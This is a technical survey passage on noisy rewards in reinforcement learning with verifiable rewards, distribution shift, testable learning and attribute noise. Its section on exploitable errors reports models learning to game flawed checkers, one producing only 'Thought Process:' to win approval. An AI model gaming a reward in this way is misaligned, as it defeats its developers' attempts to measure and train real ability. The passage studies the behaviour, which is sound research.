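Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong reference answers from that experiment, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written and an automatic checker had rejected. They inspected 20 at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original reference listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the correct answer in a different form.

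They then checked the whole set by having GPT-5 Pro, a stronger model, list the valid answers to each problem. A symbolic checker and GPT-5 compared each supposedly wrong answer with that list. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang found no errors by the GPT-5 judge in a final sample of 100, but some right answers may remain. If only 16.4% of the answers in the original set had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers about 1% of the time.

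Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set, where every reference answer was supposed to be wrong, gave lower accuracy than training on correct answers. The drop was 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from AIME and 8.5 on problems from AMC, the last two being American mathematics competitions. At best, the model roughly matched one rewarded only for boxing its answers, and at worst it scored 5.6 points lower. Smaller amounts of noise also reduced accuracy. The average drop across the benchmarks rose from 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

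The wrong reference answers were ones the model already tended to give, so it received 149% more reward from them than from correct answers. Its answers also became less varied. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

These results weaken the claim of Shao and colleagues, but contamination probably explains only part of the difference between the studies. Training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered MATH-500 scores by 5 points in the original study and 9 in the new one. If the loss grows linearly with noise between 10% and 100%, making about a sixth of the wrong answers correct would recover only about 1.5 points.

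Zhu and Kang also did not repeat the experiment with random rewards, but used random reference answers, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Such a number rarely matches the model's answer, whereas a coin toss rewards half of all answers. When one answer in a group of 16 does match, standardisation gives it an advantage of 3.9, which may be why the damage was so severe.

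Zhu and Kang tested five proposed improvements to GRPO when half of the reference answers used in training were wrong. The methods correct biases in the update, skip groups whose answers all have the same reward, or change the clipping. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct answers.

Their last experiment used real human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. In a random sample of 600 training items, Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372, or 62%. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions of the sample, then tested them on a separate set with corrected answers. Training on the original version lowered accuracy by 5.7–12.1% compared with the corrected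 one. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics results, because the errors occurred naturally and the result doesn't depend on a model that may have memorised MATH-500.

### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, it is possible to cancel the noise on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with

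(r − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

This method applies loss correction for class-conditional noise to rewards, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. If 10% of wrong answers pass (ρ0 = 0.1) and 20% of right answers fail (ρ1 = 0.2), a pass counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as the true rewards.

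The guarantee holds if the error rates ρ0 and ρ1 are accurate and sum to less than 1, and if errors depend only on whether the answer is right. It applies to the average update before clipping and the KL penalty, and doesn't bound the trained model's error.

Standard GRPO would cancel the correction, because step 3 removes any shift or change of scale in the rewards. For example, when two of eight answers pass, the passing answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the failing ones −0.58, whether a pass and a fail count as 1 and 0 or as 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards without standardising them within the group.

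They also propose a forward correction that needs only ρ1. It weights a pass by ρ1 and a fail by ρ1 − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. These weights average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the model improves by giving fewer wrong answers. The algorithm can estimate ρ1 during training by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker.

Cai and colleagues report that, with random errors at ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. They then made the false-negative rate depend on the format of the answer, 5% for low-risk formats and 45% for high-risk ones, with a false-positive rate of 20%. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters over six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the reward correction raised it to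 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker, where adding the second checker and the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

Zhu and Kang tested five methods on mathematics, including the forward correction. They gave it the true noise rates, but it still did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. It did not consistently help on the database questions either.

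The correction fails because it always rewards passing answers more than failing ones. If a reference answer is wrong, the right answer fails every time and one particular wrong answer passes every time, so the corrected reward still favours the wrong answer. In the experiment with answer formats, right answers passed at least 55% of the time and wrong ones only 20%, so right answers always had the higher average reward. To correct the rewards for a faulty question, someone would have to know that its reference answer was wrong, and they could then repair or remove the question instead.

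### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how GRPO behaves when the checker makes random errors. The outcome depends on

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1,

which is the probability that a right answer passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. For a single question, let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest case, with small updates and no KL penalty, p changes at the rate

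−c (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the size of the updates. Every other factor is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and noise only slows the process. If J is zero, p has no tendency to change. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. The model must also answer correctly some of the time to begin with. At p = 1 the rate is zero, since there are no right answers to reward.

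Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They reversed the checker's verdicts at random and trained the model for two passes through 10,239 problems. Each accuracy below is an average of five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
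| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J in every row. The noisy runs were still behind the clean runs when the experiment ended, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict faster progress without false negatives, and the run without them did worse. The rate equation explains the result better. For a question that the model answers correctly 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives, because few answers pass, and about 0.44 with only false positives, because about three quarters pass. J/σ, and therefore the speed of learning, is more than twice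 as high with only false negatives.

Adding a KL penalty changes the predicted outcome of training, because the model then settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull towards its original behaviour. Noise that lowers J weakens the pull of the rewards, so it can permanently lower accuracy.

### Random errors and wrong references

Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment that seems to contradict Zhu and Kang. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With half of the questions reversed, the model failed to learn, as expected at J = 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only slower learning.

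According to Gupta and Joshi, the studies reach different conclusions because they use different kinds of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes. The measured losses are also closer than the conclusions suggest. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered MATH-500 scores by about 4 points, and making half of the reference answers wrong lowered them by about 3. Reversing a question's rewards does more harm than giving it a wrong reference answer, because it rewards every wrong answer instead of only one.

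The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Errors that the model can exploit

Some false positives are more dangerous because the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In another study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers opening with a phrase that introduces reasoning. After the model was trained against this checker, 94% of its outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

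The theory of random errors doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If a trigger word makes wrong answers pass, training makes the word more common, so ρ0 rises and J falls. This can happen even if the error rate is low at first. It depends on whether the model initially uses the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and on how much the trigger improves an answer's chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against errors of this kind.

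A developer can estimate J by grading some of the model's answers by hand. With 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, Hoeffding's inequality gives J to within 21 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to tell a fairly good checker from a useless one. But the estimate applies only to the kind of answers the model was writing at the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

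## Data that change after training, and tests of the assumptions

A system that checks language models' answers can become less reliable when a stronger model starts writing them, even if the checker hasn't changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it is later used on.

A PAC guarantee no longer applies after the data distribution shifts, because a rule can satisfy it and still fail on inputs that are rare in training. Suppose a rule misclassifies every X-ray from a portable machine and classifies all others correctly. If 1% of a hospital's images come from portable machines, the rule's true error is 1%, and a learner with ε = 0.05 may return it. In an intensive-care unit where 60% of images come from portable machines, the same rule is wrong 60% of the time.

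### Three kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same probability of each label. For example, a second hospital may treat older patients, but a given X-ray is as likely to mean pneumonia as before. If patients over 70 make up 20% of the training data and 60% of the new hospital's patients, a learner can weight each older patient by 3 and each younger patient by 0.5. The weighted error on the training data then estimates the error at the new hospital, provided that age accounts for the whole difference between the two groups of patients.

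Under label shift, the labels become more or less common, but the inputs with each label look the same as before. For example, an influenza epidemic may make pneumonia more common in this way. Suppose a network flags 80% of pneumonia cases and 5% of other patients. Its error is 6.5% when 10% of patients have pneumonia and 11% when 40% do. Because the two flagging rates don't change, the hospital can calculate the new share p of patients with pneumonia without labeling any new patients. If the network now flags 35% of patients, then 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.35, so p is 40%.

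The labelling rule itself can also change, so that the same input gets a different label. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. The filter works only if users broadly agree on what spam is. A newsletter that the group reported as spam may be one the new user wants.

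Unlabelled inputs don't always show which kind of change has occurred. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, as in the original population, the network flags 12.5% of patients. If it starts flagging 35%, the cause could be an epidemic or a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look whiter.

### Accuracy on re-collected test sets

Models can lose accuracy on new data even when researchers try to avoid a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and giving the labellers the same instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

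| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These drops are too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error on the 10,000 new ImageNet images is about one point. Years of tuning models on the original test sets don't appear to explain them either. The newest models came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning were the cause, but they tended to lose less. Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet.

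Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models' accuracies matched those on the original ImageNet test almost exactly. A small difference in how people select images was therefore enough to cancel about five years of progress in how often a model's first five guesses included the right answer.

The ranking of the models hardly changed in this experiment, so the old test sets were still a good guide to which model to choose. In medicine, however, a 2025 study by Rafferty and Rajan found that a network's rank at one hospital could be a poor guide to its rank at another. Two hospitals differ in their patients, machines and labelling, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to hold everything constant.

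### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how much error a shift can add. In their terms, the source is the setting that supplied the training data, and the source error of a rule is its true error there. For every rule h in the hypothesis class,

error in the new setting ≤ source error + D + λ.

D is the distance between the two distributions of inputs. It compares how often two rules from the class disagree in the source and in the new setting, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of rules. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of the "HΔH-divergence".) λ belongs to the best joint rule, h*, which has the lowest total error across the two settings, and λ is that total. The proof is short:

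1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. By the definition of D, the two rules disagree at most D more often in the new setting than in the source.
3. In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus D, plus the errors of h* in both settings, which are λ.

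Suppose a disease is present when a blood reading is above 0.5. Readings at the first hospital are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those at the second from 0.2 to 1.2. The class contains every rule with a single cut-off, and the learner has chosen 0.52, which has a source error of 2%. Two cut-offs disagree on the readings between them. Cut-offs of 0 and 0.2 disagree on 20% of the first hospital's patients and none of the second's. No pair has a larger difference, so D is 20%. The correct cut-off makes no errors at either hospital, so λ is zero. The bound is therefore 22%, although the rule's error at the second hospital is only 2%.

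A learner can estimate D without labels by marking every input with the hospital it came from and searching, among the regions where two rules disagree, for the one that best separates the hospitals. The estimate needs an allowance for sampling error. For cut-offs on one reading, at 95% confidence, this allowance is 19 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital and 2.3 points with a million from each. The search is harder for richer classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) reports that all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time even for halfspaces, so practitioners use approximations.

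No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate λ. Suppose the second hospital changes its laboratory method, so that the disease now begins at a reading of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The readings and the first hospital's labels stay the same, but every cut-off now has a total error of at least 20%, and the error of the learner's rule at the second hospital rises from 2% to 18%. The change can be detected only with labels from the second hospital, and anyone who has those can measure the rule's error there directly.

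A few labels from the new setting are also useful for training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the errors on new and old examples, with weight α on the new ones. The weighted true error differs from the true error in the new setting by at most (1 − α)(D + λ). A higher α lowers this limit but makes training rely more on the small new sample. In experiments on classifying product reviews and similar texts as favourable or unfavourable, an intermediate α did better than using either source of labels alone or weighting all examples equally.

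*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without new labels, covariate shift is not enough for learning even if some rule in the class predicts well on both the training data and the new data, because the two sets of inputs may be too different. It is also not enough if the inputs are similar but no rule in the class predicts well on both. The paper also gives pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, although reweighting the training data helps greatly in one and does severe damage in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some of these settings, most of the sample can be unlabelled.

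Many neural-network methods try to make D small by learning features that look the same in both settings. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case where such features also give a low source error, but the network still fails in the new setting. For example, if one hospital stores its X-rays with black and white reversed, a method could match the two hospitals' brightness distributions perfectly while pairing dark patches in one with white patches in the other.

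### Training for the worst nearby distribution

A developer who expects a shift but can't predict it may train for the worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the rule that minimises the highest average loss on any distribution within a distance r of the training data. The usual distance is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. At r = 0, DRO is ordinary training. A larger r protects against more shifts but makes the rule more cautious.

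Most earlier theorems about DRO bounded either the loss without any shift or the worst loss over the whole set of distributions. In August 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, published finite-sample bounds for the loss in one particular new setting. Slightly rearranged, the bound for ordinary training is

new loss ≤ J + L × W + sampling error,

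and the bound for DRO is

new loss ≤ J + L × (what remains of W outside radius r) + penalty(r) + sampling error.

J is the lowest average loss that any rule in the class achieves in the source. W is the distance between the two distributions, and L is the most the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. The penalty is the most the loss of the best source rule can rise within radius r. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

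Suppose L = 1 and W = 0.2. The shift can then add up to 0.2 to the loss under ordinary training. DRO with r = 0.2 covers the new distribution, so its shift term is zero, but the penalty still applies. If the best source rule's loss rises by only 0.5 per unit of movement, the penalty is 0.1, half of what the shift can add under ordinary training. If the loss rises at the full rate of 1, the penalty is 0.2 and DRO has no advantage.

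The second outcome occurs in an example that Li and colleagues use. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training gives x = 1, and so does DRO for every r below 1. A related method, robust satisficing, sets a tolerated training loss and then limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the data move away from the training data. With a tolerance of 0.1, it gives x = 0.9. Compared with x = 1, this lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.08 if z later rises to 1.2, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.28 if z falls to 0.8.

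Robust methods require the developer to know something about the shift in the data. Li and colleagues find that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) outperforms robust satisficing when the developer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

Their bounds contain no λ because the distance W covers both inputs and labels. A change in the labelling rule therefore increases W, and nobody can measure W from unlabelled inputs. The theorems also require a loss that changes gradually as the data move. Smoother losses used in training can meet this condition, but the error rate doesn't, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a rule's boundary. The experiments concern stock ordering and delivery, so they are weak evidence on whether DRO would help with X-rays.

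### Slow drift

Some data change gradually. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mentions language models, which learn from a fixed snapshot of websites that people keep editing. In the paper's model, the learner predicts each label before seeing the recorded one. The probability of any event changes by at most Δ, the drift rate, from one example to the next.

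The learner has to decide how many past examples to use. If it uses the last W, the oldest come from a distribution that may differ from today's by WΔ. If it uses too few, sampling error dominates. For a class of VC dimension d, sampling error is about d/W under Massart noise (where every flip rate stays below a ceiling under 1/2) and √(d/W) with arbitrary labels. Setting each of these equal to WΔ gives the best window and the excess error over the best rule in the class:

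| Labels | Window | Excess error | With d = 10, Δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massart noise | √(d/Δ) | √(dΔ) | 1,000 examples, 1% |
| Arbitrary | (d/Δ²)^(1/3) | (dΔ)^(1/3) | about 4,600 examples, 4.6% |

These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The rate for arbitrary labels has been known since the 1990s, and Ma and colleagues proved the rate for Massart noise. That rate applies to every class of VC dimension d, but the method that achieves it minimises disagreement over the window, which can take exponential time.

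Ma and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces whose inputs all lie at least γ from the target's boundary. It collects examples in blocks, using the first half of each block to adjust a plane step by step and the second half to choose the best of the resulting planes. Its error is at most about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, where η is the ceiling on the flip rate. At η = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and the same Δ, this bound is 52%, no better than guessing. At η = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, it is about 9%. They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the factor Δ^(1/3), even when the label errors are purely random.

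Sudden changes violate the assumption of slow drift. Replacing a hospital's scanner overnight can change its images by far more than 0.00001. The learner also needs a steady supply of new labels, but most deployed models receive few or none.

### Testing an assumption about the inputs

Several guarantees for noisy labels assume Gaussian inputs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, asked whether an algorithm could check such an assumption before anyone relies on the result. Testable learning pairs a learner with a tester, and the pair must meet two conditions:

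- Whenever the tester has at least a 1/4 chance of accepting data from some source, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule with error at most opt + ε on that source.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4.

Repeating the test can bring both of these probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as the user likes.

When labels are noisy, an ordinary test set can't show whether a learner's rule is close to the best halfspace. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.01 returns a rule that disagrees with 25% of fresh labels. If the inputs are Gaussian and every halfspace disagrees with at least 24%, the rule is within ε of the best and the tester should accept. If some halfspace is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs aren't Gaussian, the tester should reject.

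No finite sample is enough to test whether the inputs are Gaussian if the test must detect every large difference in probabilities. For example, the inputs could come from an enormous fixed list of points that were originally drawn from a Gaussian. A sample from the list would look Gaussian until points began to repeat. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) points out that testable learning avoids this problem because the tester only has to detect differences that could mislead the learner.

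For halfspaces, the tester compares moments, which are averages of products of features. In a standard Gaussian distribution, each feature has an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. The product of two different features averages 0. The test has these steps:

1. Check that very few inputs have any extreme feature value, and reject the data otherwise.
2. Draw a fresh sample and discard the remaining inputs with extreme values, which would make the averages unreliable.
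3. Compute the average of every product of up to k features, counting repeats such as x₁²x₂.
4. Reject the data if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise accept.

Suppose images from two scanners form clusters centred at −0.9 and 0.9 on some feature, each with a standard deviation of 0.44. The feature has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so it passes the first comparisons. But its average fourth power is about 1.7 instead of 3, so the test rejects the data.

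Data can pass the test without being Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that inputs whose moments match a Gaussian's also behave like Gaussian inputs in every direction, in that few points lie far from the centre and no thin slice holds too many. Under these conditions, every halfspace has a polynomial of fairly low degree that stays close to it on average. Polynomial regression needs only such a polynomial to reach an error near opt, whatever the labels are.

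The k in the original theorem is "fairly low" only in a relative sense, since it is about 13 million at ε = 0.05. Later work reduced the running time to n^(1/ε²) for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the best learners that do no testing, but it is still impractically slow, so *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) looked for faster tests that certify only an error within a constant multiple of opt.

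Testing can also take far longer than learning. A known algorithm can learn convex sets, which are regions without dents or holes, from Gaussian inputs in time of order n^√n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n. Their proof uses a long list of fixed points like the one above. In many dimensions, most of these points lie outside the region spanned by the others, so a convex set can include or exclude each one independently. A learner therefore can't use the points it has seen to predict the rest, and a tester with a smaller sample can't distinguish the list from a true Gaussian.

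### Testing the noise as well as the inputs

The moment test doesn't use the labels, but a guarantee for Massart noise also depends on an assumption about them. In their 2026 work on halfspaces in any position, Diakonikolas and colleagues test that assumption too. When labels and a rule's answers are both +1 or −1, their product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For the correct halfspace under Massart noise with ceiling η_b, this product averages at least 1 − 2η_b in every region of the input space. If some other halfspace were much better than the learner's, then in the region where the two differ, the learner's answers would disagree with the labels more often than they agreed.

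Checking every such region would take too long, so the algorithm uses squared polynomials, which can give high weight to one region and little to the rest:

1. Find a candidate halfspace with an existing learner for Massart noise.
2. Cut the space into thin slices parallel to the candidate's boundary, and check that each holds the share of inputs that a Gaussian would put there.
3. Check that the low moments within each slice match Gaussian ones.
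4. Check that, in each slice, no squared low-degree polynomial gives the disagreements more weight than Massart noise allows.

If all the checks pass, then with high probability the candidate's error is within ε of the best halfspace's, even if the data don't satisfy the assumptions. The running time is d, now the number of features, raised to a power that grows slowly with 1/ε but in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η_b)², which is about 6 at η_b = 0.3 and 100 at η_b = 0.45. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that efficient testing can't avoid this dependence on η_b.

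### Refusing to answer after a shift

These tests assume that the data have the same distribution in training and in use. Klivans and colleagues adapted the idea to distributions that change after training. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and either returns a rule or returns nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule it returns must have error at most ε in the new setting. If the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, it must return a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes nothing about the new inputs. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that older bounds, based on distances between distributions, give polynomial-time learners no guarantee without strong assumptions about the new setting.

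One of their methods looks for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. In the blood-test example, suppose that the highest reading of a healthy patient in training is 0.49 and the lowest of a sick one is 0.53. The correct cut-off must lie between them, so only readings in that gap are uncertain. At the second hospital, 4% of readings fall there, so the learner can certify an error of at most 4%, apart from sampling error. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues allowed 22%. If 30% of the new readings fell in the gap, the learner would not certify a bound.

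When many features are involved, another of their methods compares moments:

1. Estimate the moments of the new inputs, and refuse if any differs clearly from its value in the source.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the labelled training data and use its sign as the answer.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the new data. For some classes, including halfspaces and decision trees, suitable polynomials lie just above and just below the correct rule, so the fitted polynomial stays close to that rule on both datasets. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs and no label errors, the combined method takes time d^(O(log(1/ε))), where d is the number of features. For convex sets, any such learner needs exponential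 time.

The learner may refuse more often than necessary, since it only has to accept when nothing has changed. A hospital with a different but harmless mix of patients could fail the moment test. The learner for halfspaces through the centre is more lenient and can accept any log-concave distribution with standard scaling. PQ learning refuses individual inputs instead of the whole new setting, but it depends on a kind of distribution-free learning that seems intractable even for conjunctions.

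### Changes that no test can detect

All these tests for shift compare inputs, so none can detect a change in the labelling rule. If the disease begins at 0.7 at the second hospital, the learner in the blood-test example still accepts and certifies an error of at most 4%, but its rule is wrong for 18% of patients. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that one rule is correct in both places. When no single rule is correct in both, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner of this kind can avoid a term proportional to λ.

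Tests that use the labels have a similar weakness. Labels with consistent mistakes, like the "emphysema" labels, could pass every check for Massart noise, because a simple rule may fit them with very little noise.

A test also gives no information about inputs too rare to appear in its sample. An attacker's trigger may be absent from every unlabelled input the hospital collects, and a scanner installed the week after the test can produce images unlike any in the sample.

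New labels can show that the labelling rule has changed. If the second hospital had experts diagnose 200 independent patients, the measured error would be near 18%, with a margin of 9.6 percentage points, which is inconsistent with the certified 4%.

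## Missing, imprecise and noisy inputs

The other entries in a record can be wrong as well as the label. A nurse ticks the wrong box, a thermometer reads half a degree high, or a laboratory loses a sample. The malicious noise model covers such faults because it lets an adversary replace whole examples, but no learner can guarantee 5% error once 4.8% of the examples are corrupted this way. If a clinic records 20 findings for each patient and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently, 88% of its records contain at least one mistake. A useful guarantee for such data has to exploit the correct entries, which still make up most of each record.

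### Random errors in the attributes

Under attribute noise, an input's features (also called attributes) flip at random, while its label stays correct. The learner sees only the noisy features and the label, but its rule must be accurate on the true inputs.

Goldman and Sloan (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, found that an algorithm can learn conjunctions when all attributes have the same error rate, as long as that rate is below 1/2, even if the rate is unknown. No algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise if each attribute has its own unknown rate. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, and Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, both give this limit as 2ε, where ε is the error allowed in the learned hypothesis. At ε = 0.05 the limit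 is 10%, compared with just under 50% for random label errors.

An example with two findings reproduces the limit. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are sick. The record of fever and the record of cough each match the diagnosis 88% of the time, and their mismatches are independent. Two explanations fit these records:

1. Patients are sick exactly when they have a fever. The thermometer is wrong 12% of the time. The cough record is always right, but 12% of patients have only one of the two symptoms.
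2. Patients are sick exactly when they have a cough. The cough record is wrong 12% of the time. The thermometer is always right, and again 12% of patients have only one symptom.

Both explanations produce the same records with the same frequencies, so more data can't distinguish them. The rules "fever" and "cough" give different answers for 12% of patients, and any rule the learner returns must disagree with one of them on each of those patients. The returned rule is therefore wrong for at least 6% of patients under one of the explanations. In general, an unknown noise rate of ν can force an error of ν/2, which is more than ε when ν > 2ε.

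Neither explanation could be right if the error rates were equal, because each requires one faulty record and one perfect one. Knowing the rates would show which explanation is right. Bshouty and colleagues report that Decatur and Gennaro found efficient algorithms for conjunctions and some broader classes when the learner knows every rate.

The ambiguity matters only to some users. Cheraghchi and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict labels from equally noisy records can treat the problem as one of label noise. In the example, the best prediction from the two records is wrong for 12% of patients under either explanation, so the clinic doesn't need to know which is true. But if the clinic buys an accurate thermometer and uses the rule "fever", its error falls to zero under the first explanation and stays at 12% under the second. A researcher who wants to know which symptom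 defines the disease also needs to know which explanation is true.

Disagreement minimisation performs poorly under attribute noise, even below the limit. For conjunctions of up to k features, Cheraghchi and colleagues note that trying every rule works only for noise rates up to ε/(2k). With five features and ε = 0.05, the highest tolerable noise rate is 0.5%. The tolerance is low because an error in any one of a conjunction's features can change its output.

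Attribute noise is even more damaging for parity rules. With random label errors, a modest sample contains enough information to identify a parity rule, although no known method finds it quickly. Attribute noise removes that information. If a parity rule depends on 100 bits and each bit flips with probability 0.1, applying the correct rule to the noisy record gives the right label only 50.00000001% of the time. Bshouty and colleagues proved that when all inputs are equally likely, no algorithm can learn parity from a polynomial number of examples under almost any attribute noise, even if it knows the noise rates exactly.

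Cheraghchi and colleagues responded by relaxing the goal. Their learner may return a list of rules, as long as one of them is accurate. In the clinic's case the list would be "fever" and "cough", and a few careful temperature measurements could settle the matter. Their algorithm learns conjunctions of k features:

1. Every feature in the true rule is present in every positive example, so among those examples its record varies only through noise. The algorithm keeps the features whose records vary independently of each other there.
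2. It discards features that have little relation to the label.
3. It lists every small combination of the features that remain.

The algorithm requires the true features to be at least pairwise independent, but fever and cough seldom are. When every flip rate is below 1/2 − γ, its running time is polynomial in (k/(εγ))^k, an expression that equals 27 million for three features with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.2. For some distributions with dependent features, the length of any adequate list is exponential in k.

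### Certifying a prediction against small changes

Inputs can also be slightly wrong when a finished model is in use, sometimes on purpose. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using changes too small for people to notice. The most successful of the many heuristic defences is adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training set. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defences, so resisting one attack does not show that a model will resist others.

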